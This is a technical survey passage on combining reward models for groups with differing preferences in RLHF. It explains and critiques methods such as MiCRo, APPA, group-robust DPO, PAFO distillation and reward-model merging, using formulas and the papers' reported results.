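All the weights so far are the same for every prompt. A gating network, or router, makes them depend on the input. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, train one together with $K$ reward models. For a prompt $x$, the gate outputs weights $f_k(x)$ that add up to 1, and the predicted chance that people prefer $y_1$ is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k(x)\,\sigma\big(r_k(x,y_1) - r_k(x,y_2)\big)$$

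The training data are ordinary comparisons with no record of who made them. An extra loss term discourages the gate from putting all its weight on one model.

If the reward models match real groups, the best weight for a group on each kind of prompt is its share of the comparisons on that kind of prompt. A minority that supplies most of the comparisons about religious fasting would get most of the weight there, which is an improvement on using the same weights for every prompt. Where it supplies a fifth of the comparisons, the gate would give it a fifth of the weight, and the majority would still have more influence.

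Shen and colleagues also prove that a single Bradley-Terry model has a minimum error when subgroups disagree. This error arises because the model can't identify which subgroup is choosing. However, their mixture can't either until a further stage of training supplies more information.

In that stage, the developer adds context to the prompt, such as an instruction that humour matters, along with a few comparisons made under that instruction. For each comparison, the method multiplies each model's weight by $e^{-L_k/\tau}$, where $L_k$ is that model's loss on the comparison and $\tau$ sets how quickly the weights change. It then rescales the weights to add up to 1. For example, if two models start with equal weights and assign probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4 to the observed choice, their new weights with $\tau = 1$ are two thirds and one third. The gate then learns to predict these weights from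 the context.

With 50 such examples per criterion, average accuracy rose from 76.3% for a single reward model to 78.3% on HelpSteer2, a dataset of rated responses, and from 65.9% to 82.2% on RPR, whose comparisons each come with a stated criterion. But on RPR, accuracy fell from 68.1% to 62.9% for creativity and from 83.8% to 75.3% for storytelling. The subgroups here were qualities of a response, not groups of people. To use the method for people, a developer would have to put the group into the context, which would produce a different reward for each group.

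*PrefMoE* (2026) deals with annotators who judge sequences of states and actions by conflicting criteria. It uses a gate whose weights depend on the sequence being scored. Using such a gate to combine groups' preferences would be risky, because two responses to the same prompt could get different weights. If the gate put all the weight for response A on the majority's model, the combined reward would be 0.9 and the minority's score of 0.1 would have no effect.

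### Meta Reward Modeling

Meta Reward Modeling, the method of Cai and colleagues, also learns weights, but for a different purpose. It gives each user $i$ a reward built from $K$ base reward functions that all users share:

$$r_i(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{i,k}\,\phi_k(x,y)$$

Most users supply only a few comparisons, so the method learns starting weights $w_0$ that it can adapt well to a new user with little data. Training has two nested loops.

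1. For each user in a small batch, start from $w_0$ and take one gradient step on a tenth of that user's comparisons. This produces the user's own weights.
2. Measure the loss of those weights on the user's remaining comparisons.
3. Update $w_0$ and the base functions to reduce that loss, then move on to the next batch.

This is meta-learning in the usual sense of learning how to adapt. Averaged over all users, it would favour the ones who are easy to fit. Cai and colleagues therefore multiply each user's loss $\mathcal{L}_i$ by a weight that rises with the loss:

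$$\sum_i \sigma\!\left(\frac{\mathcal{L}_i - \tau}{\gamma}\right)\mathcal{L}_i$$

By default, the threshold $\tau$ separates the hardest half of the users in the batch from the rest, and $\gamma$ controls how sharply the weight changes around $\tau$. With the paper's setting of $\gamma = 0.5$, a user whose loss is 0.5 above the threshold gets a weight of 0.73, and one whose loss is 0.5 below gets 0.27.

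They tested the method on PRISM, in which 1,287 people judged chatbot responses, and on comparisons of Reddit summaries by 40 annotators. Its best accuracy was 65.3% on PRISM and 69.6% on Reddit with 100 training comparisons per user, against 64.4% and 67.8% for one reward model fitted to everyone. Part of that gain comes from using a newer pretrained model to supply the input features. With the older features that most of the competing methods used, its accuracy was 64.9% and 68.8%.

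The objective for hard-to-fit users made little difference. Among new users on PRISM, it raised average accuracy for the worst-scoring tenth from 37.2% to 37.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.8 points across random splits of the data. Both figures are well below the 50% expected from guessing, but this doesn't prove that the model had reversed these users' preferences. If every user had a true accuracy of 65% and ten test comparisons, the worst-scoring tenth would average about 37% by chance.

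The method produces a separate reward for each user and never combines them, so despite its name it isn't a meta-reward model in the sense used here. The starting weights can't serve as a shared reward either. Cai and colleagues train them to be a good starting point for adapting to each user, and for two users with opposite preferences that could be a point halfway between them, where the reward scores all responses equally. A developer could use the method to fit reward models for small groups, but would still need a rule for combining them. Cai and colleagues measured only how well the rewards predict choices and did not train a policy.

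### How APPA adjusts its weights

APPA, the method of Srewa and colleagues, produces one shared reward. It starts with roughly equal weights for the groups and shifts weight during training towards those the policy has served worst. The method works in a federated setting, where groups keep their data private and send only scores to a central server.

The group scores come from the predictor in *PluralLLM* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025), a small transformer that sees a few examples of how a group answered survey questions and predicts how the group would answer another. Groups train copies of the model on their own data, and the server averages the copies, weighting each group by how much data it has. On Pew Research Center surveys, this federated version scored about 4% higher than a centrally trained one on groups left out of training. Weighting by data could still make the predictor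 less accurate for small groups, which may give the majority an advantage before APPA combines the scores.

Each round of APPA then works as follows.

1. The policy answers a batch of multiple-choice survey questions. In one task, it gives the percentage of people who would choose each option, and in the other it ranks the options.
2. Each group uses the frozen predictor, with a few of its own examples, to estimate how its members would answer. It scores the policy's answer between 0 and 1 by how closely the two match.
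3. The server calculates weights from a running history of each group's average score. With $h_g$ as the history up to the previous round,

$$\alpha_g = \frac{e^{(1-h_g)/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{(1-h_j)/T}}, \qquad T = 0.1$$

4. The server checks how equal the groups' scores are in the current batch and combines them by one of two formulas, given below.
5. PPO updates the policy on the combined reward, with a KL penalty.
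6. The server updates each history to 0.8 times its old value plus 0.2 times the group's average score in this round.

The formula in step 3 is a reversed softmax, so a group with a lower history gets a higher weight. For two groups with histories of 0.6 and 0.8, the exponents are 4 and 2, and the weights are 0.88 and 0.12. The temperature $T$ controls how unequal the weights are; at $T = 1$, they would be 0.55 and 0.45. The histories start at zero, so the weights take time to separate. If the two groups score 0.6 and 0.8 in every round, the weights are 0.60 and 0.40 after one round and 0.86 and 0.14 after ten.

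To check for equality, the server takes the groups' scores on each question and divides their standard deviation by their mean. This ratio is the coefficient of variation, $c$. The fairness index is the average of $1/(1+c^2)$ over the questions, so it equals 1 when all groups always score the same. If the index is at least 0.99, the server uses the plain mean of the scores. Otherwise it uses

$$R = \log\left(\frac{1}{G}\sum_{g} e^{\alpha_g r_g}\right)$$

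A fairness index of 0.99 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 10% of the mean. Two groups that score 0.6 and 0.8 on every question have an index of 0.98, so the adaptive formula applies. At 0.65 and 0.75, the index is 0.995 and the server goes back to the mean, although the groups' scores still differ by 0.1.

### What the adaptive formula rewards

The formula resembles the log-mean-exp rule, but with a separate $\alpha_g$ for each group and no division by $\alpha$. Its derivative shows how much the combined reward rises when one group's score rises slightly:

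$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial r_g} = \frac{\alpha_g\, e^{\alpha_g r_g}}{\sum_j e^{\alpha_j r_j}}$$

If one of two groups has a history and current score of 0.6 and the other has 0.8 for both, the derivatives are 0.53 and 0.05, respectively. The lower-scoring group therefore has 92% of the influence, slightly more than its weight of 0.88. The effect is weaker with more groups. If one group out of 20 has fallen to 0.6 and the rest are at 0.8, it has about 31% of the influence. The other groups always keep some influence, whereas the minimum rule gives them none.

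The factor $\alpha_g$ accounts for most of this protection. The exponential works against it by giving more influence to groups that already like the response. Suppose two groups have equal histories and therefore weights of 0.5 each. A response that they score at 0.9 and 0.1 gets a combined reward of 0.270, and one that both score at 0.5 gets 0.250. The responses would tie under the mean, and the second would rank higher under the minimum. APPA's formula thus slightly favours responses with unequal scores when no group has fallen behind on average. Srewa and colleagues acknowledge that a group with a larger $\alpha_g$ isn't guaranteed more influence on every response.

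The derivatives also sum to much less than 1, and to about $1/G$ when there are many groups. With the same KL penalty, the adaptive formula would therefore influence the policy less than the mean does, although standardising the rewards before each update may offset this.

Because the weights depend on histories, APPA protects groups that do badly on average over many questions, which makes it closer to MaxMin-RLHF than to taking the minimum for each response. The weights therefore also depend on the absolute level of each group's scores. If one group's answers are inherently harder to match, its history stays low and its weight stays high even when the policy can't improve that group's scores.

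### Results for APPA

Srewa and colleagues also included APPA in their survey experiments comparing the equal-weight mean with the minimum. The groups are countries in the international survey and demographic groups in the US survey. The table gives the average score of the worst-off group. All measures run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The "Before" column gives scores for the model after supervised fine-tuning but before reinforcement learning.

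| Task | Survey | Model | Before | Mean | Minimum | APPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentages | International | Gemma-2-2B | 0.779 | 0.812 | 0.808 | 0.843 |
| Percentages | International | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.781 | 0.802 | 0.801 | 0.834 |
| Percentages | International | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.724 | 0.706 | 0.786 | 0.809 |
| Percentages | US | Gemma-2-2B | 0.714 | 0.823 | 0.828 | 0.842 |
| Percentages | US | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.601 | 0.824 | 0.811 | 0.841 |
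| Ranking | International | Gemma-2-2B | 0.329 | 0.359 | 0.420 | 0.461 |
| Ranking | International | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.450 | 0.417 | 0.431 | 0.487 |
| Ranking | International | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.351 | 0.353 | 0.409 | 0.429 |
| Ranking | US | Gemma-2-2B | 0.318 | 0.309 | 0.312 | 0.315 |
| Ranking | US | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.253 | 0.270 | 0.294 | 0.285 |
| Ranking | US | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.239 | 0.210 | 0.237 | 0.230 |

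Of the three rules, APPA gave the worst-off group the highest score in nine of these eleven cases. Its clearest success was on the international survey, where it also had the highest average score across groups for every model and both tasks. The worst-off group's gain there did not come with a lower average.

APPA's results for ranking answers to the US survey are much weaker. The minimum did better than APPA for the worst-off group with Llama and Qwen. With Gemma and Qwen, the worst-off group scored lower after APPA than before any reinforcement learning. The mean also gave Gemma a higher average score than APPA, 0.518 against 0.503. The only combination missing from the table is Qwen predicting percentages for the US survey, where the minimum's average score was 0.823 and APPA's was 0.780. Srewa and colleagues attribute this gap to the model's small size.

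The APPA paper reports that APPA improved the worst-off group's score by up to 28% over the mean. That figure comes from Gemma on the international ranking task, where the group's score was 0.461 with APPA and 0.359 with the mean. The score was 0.434 before any fine-tuning, so APPA raised it by about 6%, and most of the 28% gap comes from the mean lowering it.

The fairness index is harder to interpret, because two groups that both score 0.1 have the same perfect index as two that both score 0.9. Supervised fine-tuning raised Gemma's average score for predicting percentages on the international survey from 0.682 to 0.786, but raised the index only from 0.939 to 0.940. The reported index values are also oddly regular. In that task, the index was 0.030 lower under the mean than under the minimum in eight of nine combinations of model and measure. Separate training runs would rarely differ by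 such a constant amount, so the scores are better evidence than the index.

The scores also have a more basic limit, because PluralLLM supplied both the training reward and the answers against which Srewa and colleagues tested the policy. If its predictions for a country are wrong, the policy learns the wrong answers and the test counts them as correct. The results show that APPA matches PluralLLM's predictions for each group, but the match with real people could be worse, especially for groups with little data. The experiments also don't vary the groups' sizes. They test protection for the worst-off group, which need not be a minority.

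### The earlier federated comparison

An earlier version of the method appears in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, which compared the minimum, maximum, mean and adaptive rules on the international survey with one Gemma model. The adaptive rule returned to the mean when the fairness index reached 0.9, rather than 0.99 as in APPA.

This difference matters because the fairness index for two of the reward measures, Wasserstein distance and cosine similarity, was already 0.98 and 0.97 before reinforcement learning began. With a threshold of 0.9, the adaptive formula would not have switched on. The results fit this explanation, since the adaptive rule and the mean have the same Wasserstein and Kendall scores to two decimal places, both on average and for the worst-off group. These runs probably both tested only the mean, so they can't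 support the paper's recommendation to combine the adaptive rule with either reward.

The adaptive weights assume that higher scores are better, but the paper prints two of its rewards, Wasserstein and KL, as distances, where lower is better. A developer who applied the printed formulas directly would give the highest weight to the best-served group, because that group would have the lowest score history.

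The ranking task avoids this problem because higher scores are better on all its measures. The next table shows the results of training on the Borda score, which gives credit for each option placed in the right position, with more credit for positions near the top.

| Rule | Fairness index | Average score | Worst-off group's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Mean | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
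| Minimum | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Maximum | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.45 |

The adaptive rule had the highest average score, but the mean did slightly better for the worst-off group. The paper's text gives the adaptive rule's worst-group score as 0.61, which is its average score. When the reward was 1 for an exactly correct ranking and 0 for anything else, the mean and the maximum again gave the worst-off group a higher Borda score than the adaptive rule (0.44 against 0.42). These gaps are small enough to be chance, but they give no sign that adapting the weights achieved its purpose of helping the worst-off group.

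### Reweighting groups without a reward model

Adaptive weights don't require reward models. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, apply them to direct preference optimisation (DPO). Their method shares the initials GRPO with the reinforcement learning algorithm described earlier but is unrelated to it. It aims to minimise the loss of the group that the policy fits worst:

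$$\min_\pi \max_g \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi, \mathcal{D}_g)$$

Each training step draws a comparison from the data and multiplies the weight of that comparison's group by a number that grows with the loss. The step then rescales all the weights to add up to 1 and updates the policy in proportion to the group's new weight. A correction for group size compensates for small groups being drawn less often. The weights depend on each group's loss accumulated throughout training, whereas old scores gradually fade from APPA's histories.

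Ramesh and colleagues tested a variant with a squared loss on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, using Gemma-2B. Compared with the same training without group weights, the method lowered the highest loss among the countries and raised the lowest accuracy. The weights rose for two countries on which the model started out less accurate. If the paper numbers the countries in the order it lists them, these were Egypt and Japan. Japan had the most data of the five, so in that case the method was not simply helping the countries with the least data.

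The loss measures how poorly the policy predicts a group's choices, not how dissatisfied its members are. A group that chooses inconsistently will have a high loss under any policy, so it can keep a large weight without benefiting from it. Ramesh and colleagues note that focusing on the worst group can lower average performance, and they offer a setting that balances worst-group performance against the average.

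The method also adds the group's name to every prompt, so the policy can give Nigeria and Japan different answers. A single policy trained for everyone with a meta-reward model has to give both the same answer.

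## Distilling group reward models into a single reward model

A meta-reward model that combines the groups' scores has to run every group's reward model on every response, so the compute it needs grows with the number of groups. Distillation avoids this by training one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of other models, its teachers. It also helps when a developer wants to personalise the reward but doesn't know which group a user belongs to. If the developer knew the group, they could run only that group's model, such as one of the country-specific models in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026).

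Image recognition researchers used this idea earlier. *Fair Distillation* (2024) trains one teacher per demographic group on medical images and distils the teachers into a single model. *MST-KD* (2024) does the same for face recognition, with one teacher per ethnicity, and its students were more accurate and less biased than students of generalist teachers. Each face has one correct identity, so nothing in the task makes these teachers disagree, whereas group reward models often contradict each other.

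### How PAFO works

PAFO, the method of Zhao and colleagues, distils group reward models into one personalised model. Besides the prompt and the response, the model receives an embedding (a learned list of numbers tied to the user's ID) and a short history of earlier prompts with responses that the user liked. Training takes four steps.

1. Train a reward model on everyone's comparisons. It leans towards the majority, so it serves as the majority's teacher.
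2. For each minority group, copy this model and train the copy further on that group's comparisons alone. The result is the group's specialist.
3. For each training pair, use the group label to pick the teacher. Calculate the teacher's margin $m_T$, which is its score for the response the user chose minus its score for the one they rejected.
4. Start the student as a copy of a randomly chosen minority specialist. Train it on all the data to match both the teachers' margins and the users' choices.

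If $m_S$ is the student's margin on a pair, the loss for that pair is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\alpha \log q_S \;-\; (1-\alpha)\big[q_T \log q_S + (1-q_T)\log(1-q_S)\big], \qquad q_S = \sigma(m_S),\;\; q_T = \sigma(m_T)$$

The first term is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. The second is the distillation loss, which is lowest when the student gives the user's choice the same probability as the teacher does. Zhao and colleagues tried values of $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.8.

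Suppose a minority user's specialist has a margin of 1.5 on a pair, the student has a margin of −0.5, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The specialist gives the user's choice a probability of 0.82 and the student gives it 0.38. The Bradley-Terry loss is 0.97, the distillation loss is 0.88, and the total is 0.93. The derivative of the total with respect to $m_S$ is −0.53, so training raises the student's margin. If the developer had used the majority's teacher, with a margin of −2, the distillation term would have pushed the student's margin down, and the derivative of the total would have been only −0.18.

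The full loss trains the student towards a probability of $\alpha + (1-\alpha)q_T$, which is 0.91 here. The user's choice already provides the label, so the teacher adds only a degree of confidence. The target is higher for pairs where the teacher assigns that choice a higher probability.

### Results on simulated users

Zhao and colleagues tested PAFO with Qwen3-4B on Personal-LLM and DSP, the two benchmarks on which the standard reward model did badly for minorities. Both benchmarks use simulated users. Personal-LLM adapts *PersonalLLM* (2024), which builds each user from a random mixture of existing reward models. Zhao and colleagues give almost all of each user's weight to one of ten models. A user's support is the average share of other users who agree with that user's choices. The minority, 15 users out of 100, therefore consists mostly of copies of the reward models that disagree most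 with the rest.

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2023) introduced DSP in *Everyone Deserves A Reward*. They had ChatGPT answer each question in four roles, as a practitioner in academia, business, entertainment, and literature and art, and kept the original answers as a fifth, "normal" style. Zhao and colleagues simulated 500 users who each always prefer one style. Of these users, 60% prefer academic answers and 25% prefer business answers. The minority types are the users who prefer one of the other three styles.

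The next table gives accuracy in percent. P-RLHF, the personalised model that PAFO builds on, uses no distillation. The regularised version adds a penalty for differences between users' rewards, and the reweighted version gives minority comparisons more weight in the loss.

| Model | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Bradley-Terry | 56.67 | 87.88 | 31.47 | 78.76 |
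| VPL (personalised) | 50.33 | 86.71 | 30.91 | 77.18 |
| GPO (personalised) | 34.00 | 88.82 | 33.73 | 78.22 |
| P-RLHF | 70.33 | 89.29 | 69.67 | 78.40 |
| Regularised | 71.33 | 90.06 | 69.13 | 78.98 |
| Reweighted | 73.33 | 90.12 | 72.73 | 76.38 |
| Minority specialist | 86.67 | 74.47 | 82.73 | 49.41 |
| Distillation without routing | 71.33 | 90.29 | 69.60 | 78.85 |
| Fine-tuning in place of distillation | 73.67 | 89.53 | 67.40 | 77.84 |
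| PAFO | 75.00 | 91.06 | 74.47 | 78.72 |

Compared with P-RLHF, PAFO raised minority accuracy by 4.7 points on Personal-LLM and 4.8 on DSP. The specialists gained 16.3 and 13.1 points, so PAFO's student recovered about 29% and 37% of those gains. But the specialists could not replace the student, because their majority accuracy fell by 15 points on Personal-LLM and 29 on DSP.

Routing accounts for most of the minority's gain. When the general model was the student's teacher for every pair, minority accuracy rose by only one point on Personal-LLM and not at all on DSP. The evidence for distillation is mixed. Continuing to fine-tune the minority specialist without distillation achieved about 70% of PAFO's gain on Personal-LLM, but on DSP it left the minority worse off than P-RLHF did.

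The Personal-LLM gain is also small in absolute terms. With 20 test pairs for each of the 15 minority users, 4.7 points is 14 pairs out of 300, and each accuracy has a standard error of about 2.5 points. The DSP gain is more convincing because it is measured on 1,500 test pairs, if each user there also has 20. Zhao and colleagues report no repeated training runs or margins of error for either dataset. They varied the share of users counted as the minority from 10% to 20%, and PAFO beat P-RLHF for both groups each time.

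The reweighted model came within five test pairs of PAFO on Personal-LLM's minority, even though Zhao and colleagues increased the minority's weight only slightly. They tried weights of 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 and, among the settings that improved fairness, chose the one with the highest majority accuracy. A minority with 15% of the data needs a weight of about 5.7 to count as much in total as the majority. Stronger reweighting might have matched PAFO's minority accuracy, though possibly by lowering majority accuracy further.

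### What remains without information about the user

After training, PAFO doesn't need a group label, but it still needs the user's ID and history, which can reveal nearly the same information. In an example Zhao and colleagues give from DSP, someone asks for three things needed for a successful job hunt. A user who prefers the literary style chose an answer in rhyming verse over one that began "As an experienced researcher". PAFO gave this choice a 66% chance, compared with 2% for P-RLHF. When styles differ this visibly, a single liked response in the history can be enough to identify the user's group. Adding one past example to PAFO's input improved its accuracy much more than adding a second.

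Zhao and colleagues don't report PAFO's accuracy with both the ID and the history removed, but DSP's design limits it. Each comparison sets a response in the user's preferred style against one in a randomly chosen other style. A model with no information about the user has to rank the styles the same way for everyone. If it recognised every style perfectly and ranked them by popularity, it would get 93% of the majority's pairs right and 25% of the minority's. If it put the three minority styles on top, it would get 75% of the minority's pairs right but only 18% of the majority's. If such a model matched PAFO's minority accuracy of 74.47%, its majority accuracy could be at most about 19%. PAFO's majority accuracy is 78.72%, so the student must be able to tell users apart.

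A single reward model retains more of a minority's preferences when the groups partly agree. The standard Bradley-Terry model, which receives no user information, predicted the minority's preferences slightly better than chance on Personal-LLM but far worse than chance on DSP. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) also found that reward models without a user profile scored above chance on personal preferences, and attributed this to partial overlap between those preferences and general ones. This overlap doesn't help a minority on questions where its preferences differ from everyone else's.

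New users are a practical case of missing information. PAFO's user embeddings follow *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024). In one version of that paper's method, each known user's embedding is a common part plus a personal offset. A new user gets only the common part, which represents preferences that users share. A new user with minority preferences would therefore get much the same reward as everyone else until they build up a history.

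A developer who wants to train one policy for everyone has this problem with every user, because the reward can depend only on the prompt and the response. Let $\eta(g)$ be group $g$'s share of the data, $p_g$ the true probability that its members prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$, and $q_g$ its teacher's estimate of that probability. The student's best prediction under PAFO's loss is then

$$q = \sum_g \eta(g)\,\big[\alpha\, p_g + (1-\alpha)\, q_g\big]$$

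If the teachers are accurate, $q_g = p_g$ and this is the same share-weighted average that a pooled reward model learns, so training a separate reward model for each group and then distilling them would not help the minority.

The developer could instead combine the teachers' scores by a rule such as the minimum, then train a student to imitate the combined score. The developer would then no longer need to run every group's model, but any protection for the minority would come from the rule. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* argues for keeping several rewards, because a single number risks oversimplifying real differences of opinion.

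### Whether every group gains

Zhao and colleagues aim for a Pareto improvement, which makes at least one group better off and none worse off, but their tables can't fully establish one. On DSP they average the three minority styles into one figure and the two majority styles into another, so a loss of accuracy for users who prefer business answers could be offset by a gain for those who prefer academic answers. They also define a group's utility as the average log probability the model gives to the group's choices, but they report accuracy, which ignores how confident the model is.

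The claim also depends on which model PAFO is compared with. PAFO beats P-RLHF on all four averages, although its gain of 0.3 points for DSP's majority could easily be chance. For that majority, PAFO and the standard Bradley-Terry model are level, at 78.72% and 78.76%, and the regularised model does slightly better, at 78.98%.

A distilled reward model could narrow the gap between groups and still be less accurate for all of them. *Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models* (2026) compared distilled speech recognition models with their teachers in 27 settings. Distillation narrowed the gaps between demographic groups in 21 of them, but every group's error rate rose.

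*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) formalises a trade-off between accuracy and fairness in reward models. A model can still improve on both if training left it short of the best available trade-off. This was probably the case on DSP, where PAFO got 78.1% of all pairs right. A model that recognised the styles perfectly and always ranked them by popularity would get 82.5% right without any information about the user.

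Zhao and colleagues also offer a theorem. It writes each distillation step as a weighted sum of the groups' utility gradients, plus a covariance term. (A group's gradient is the direction in which changing the model's parameters raises that group's utility fastest.) The weight on a group is the average, over its pairs, of

$$a = \frac{\sigma(m_T) - \sigma(m_S)}{1 - \sigma(m_S)}$$

The theorem states that these weights are never negative. The proof assumes, without giving a reason, that the teacher always gives the user's choice at least as high a probability as the student does. But when the teacher gives that choice a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.8, $a$ is −1.

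A few such pairs can outweigh many others, because $a$ can't exceed 1 but has no lower limit. Suppose that on three of every four pairs the teacher gives the user's choice 0.8 and the student gives it 0.6, while on the fourth the teacher gives it 0.6 and the student 0.95. The teacher is more confident on average, but the group's weight is about −1.4. PAFO's full loss makes such pairs likely because its target, $\alpha + (1-\alpha)q_T$, is always above $q_T$, so a student that reaches the target is more confident than its teacher.

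Even non-negative weights would not guarantee a gain for every group. Suppose a model has two parameters, and the gradient of one group's utility is $(1, 0)$ and another's is $(-2, 1)$. Equal weights give a step in the direction $(-0.5, 0.5)$, which lowers the first group's utility. The claim that PAFO is a Pareto improvement therefore depends on its experiments.

### Specialists for different subjects

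Distillation can recover much more of the specialists' ability when they don't disagree. *RM-OPD* (Su, Pan and colleagues, 2026) distils three specialist reward models, for maths, code and safety, into a single student. These are generative reward models, which write a critique of two responses before naming the better one. The student writes a critique, and the specialist for that subject assigns a probability to each token. If the specialist gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student gave it 0.3, the student receives a positive signal of $\log 2$, or about 0.69. The signal is negative when the specialist's probability is lower than the student's.

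With a 7-billion-parameter model, the student scored 86.0% on maths (against 86.9% for the specialist), 73.9% on code (against 74.1%) and 78.6% on safety (against 76.4%). PAFO's student fell much further short of its minority specialists. One likely reason is that the prompt shows whether a question is about maths or safety, so the first student can follow a different specialist on each, whereas two groups of people can want opposite answers to the same prompt.

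Su and colleagues also found that the largest source of training signal can crowd out the others. Maths critiques were long and supplied 63% of the tokens, against 22% for code and 15% for safety. To correct for this, the team multiplied each subject's signal by its target share divided by its actual share. Without the correction, accuracy fell by 3.4 points on code and 2.5 on safety, but barely changed on maths.

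PAFO has no such correction, so pairs from a 15% minority make up 15% of its distillation loss. Giving the minority and the majority equal shares would multiply the minority's loss by 3.3 and the majority's by 0.59. This might help a personalised student recover more of the specialists' accuracy, but neither paper tests it on groups of people.

### Merging the models' parameters

A developer can also merge group reward models by averaging their parameters, without training a student. If every group's reward is linear in the same features, $r_u = \langle \theta_u, \phi(x,y)\rangle$, then

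$$\Big\langle \sum_u w_u\theta_u,\; \phi(x,y)\Big\rangle = \sum_u w_u\, r_u(x,y)$$

so merging gives exactly the weighted mean of the groups' scores. For neural networks the match is approximate. *Merge and Guide* (2025) merged models that predict rewards for qualities such as harmlessness, and got nearly the same results as from averaging their predictions, at much lower cost. Merging therefore has the strengths and weaknesses of the mean, and averaging parameters can't reproduce the minimum or the product.

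Other work uses merging for efficiency or robustness. *UMM-RM* (2025) merges the parts of a single reward model to make it harder for a policy to exploit. *Trade-offs in Ensembling, Merging and Routing Among Parameter-Efficient Experts* (2026) found that distilling a combination of language models was slightly more accurate than averaging their parameters with equal weights, but needed a second stage of training.

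Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity*, show how merging reward models affects groups with opposite preferences. They simulated 40 users in four groups, who wanted elementary or PhD-level answers and humorous or serious ones. In each of 200 rounds, five users trained copies of a shared reward model on their own data, and a server averaged the copies. Each user then fine-tuned the final model for ten steps. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

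| Group sizes | Reward model | Before fine-tuning | After ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | One per group | 92.20 | 91.45 |
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | Merged | 50.40 | 93.45 |
| 15, 15, 5, 5 | One per group | 92.10 | 91.50 |
| 15, 15, 5, 5 | Merged | 61.80 | 61.75 |
| 15, 15, 5, 5 | Merged, with every group in each round | 54.95 | 92.35 |

With equal groups, the opposite preferences cancelled out and the merged model did no better than chance. It was still a good starting point for personalisation. Kim and colleagues explain that all the users' models had learned to detect humour and difficulty, so fine-tuning only had to set which side each user preferred.

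When the groups were unequal in size, the merged model reflected the majority's preferences. Before fine-tuning, its accuracy was about 98% for one of the large groups and 10% for one of the small ones. On the pairs it got wrong, it scored the wrong response higher by an average of 27, compared with 2.3 when the groups were equal, and ten steps of fine-tuning were too few to reverse this. Including every group in each round fixed the problem. Doubling the number of rounds mostly fixed it too, and ten steps of fine-tuning then brought the ordinary merged model to 90.55% accuracy.

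These repairs help only if each user gets a fine-tuned copy. If the ordinary merged model were used as a shared reward for one policy, it would train the policy against the small groups' preferences. The version that includes every group in each round would be closer to neutral, so it would push the policy only slightly towards either side on difficulty or humour.

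## Tests on the preferences of real people

Most of the evidence so far comes from simulated people or from a model's predictions of survey answers. Fewer studies use ratings and choices from real people, and most of these test reward models or policies for one group at a time. Two studies of small discussion groups combined several people's predicted preferences and then asked those people what they thought of the result.

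### What each kind of evidence can show

In a simulation, the researcher writes the minority's preferences and so knows exactly what would satisfy them. The researcher can also shrink the minority from 20% of the data to 1% without changing anything else. Simulations are therefore good for finding which step of a method loses a known preference. They can't show whether real minorities' preferences are as consistent as a simulated preference for short film reviews, or conflict as much with the majority's.

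Predicted survey answers are based on real opinions, but a model generates the answers used for training and testing, as in the APPA experiments. People also may not want a chatbot to repeat their opinions. Someone who opposes a wealth tax may still want a chatbot to set out both sides, so a chatbot that matches a group's survey answers could disappoint the group.

Human choices avoid both problems but bring others. Nobody knows the true reward, people contradict themselves, and small groups provide little data. Recorded choices between old responses can test a reward model, but people must judge the new policy's own responses to show whether that policy serves a minority better.

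Much of this research uses PRISM, a dataset of 8,011 conversations that about 1,500 people from 75 countries had with 21 language models. The participants described themselves in a survey and scored the models' responses, and researchers turn the scores into comparisons. *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) lists 892 White, 117 Black and 8 Indigenous users in PRISM. By religion, it lists 711 non-religious users, 458 Christians, 29 Muslims, 5 Hindus and 3 Sikhs. PRISM covers many minorities, but most of them have too few users to train a reward model or test one reliably.

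### Reward models for seven countries

*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* presents SCPO, a way to fit a reward model to one country's raters. The researchers tested it on PRISM users from Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. They left out the US and the UK because they took those countries to represent majority opinion.

SCPO starts from a general reward model, $r_{\text{glo}}$, trained on broad preference data. It keeps a country's comparison only if the general model gives the chosen response $y_w$ less than a set probability, 50% by default. It then fine-tunes the general model on the remaining comparisons, with each one's loss multiplied by

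$$W = \min\Big(e^{(r_{\text{glo}}(x,y_w)\,-\,r_{\text{glo}}(x,y_l))/\beta},\; 1\Big)$$

Here $\beta$ is a temperature, set to 1 by default, not the strength of the KL penalty. If the general model scores the chosen response 3 units below the rejected one, the comparison gets a weight of 0.05. The weighting is meant to reduce the influence of mistakes and harmful content. An earlier draft of the paper, *Multi-Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, gives an example from the extreme end of the data, an answer about cheesecake that ended in stray computer code. But the formula also gives the least weight to real preferences on which a country differs sharply from the mainstream.

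The next table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the seven countries, for a small reward model from the OpenAssistant project. The last column covers only the test comparisons where a country's raters disagreed with the general model.

| Reward model | All comparisons | Disagreements with the general model |
|---|---|---|
| General model | 58.6 | 0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the country's data | 62.1 | 27.4 |
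| Filtering only | 46.9 | 63.0 |
| Weighting only | 61.1 | 18.2 |
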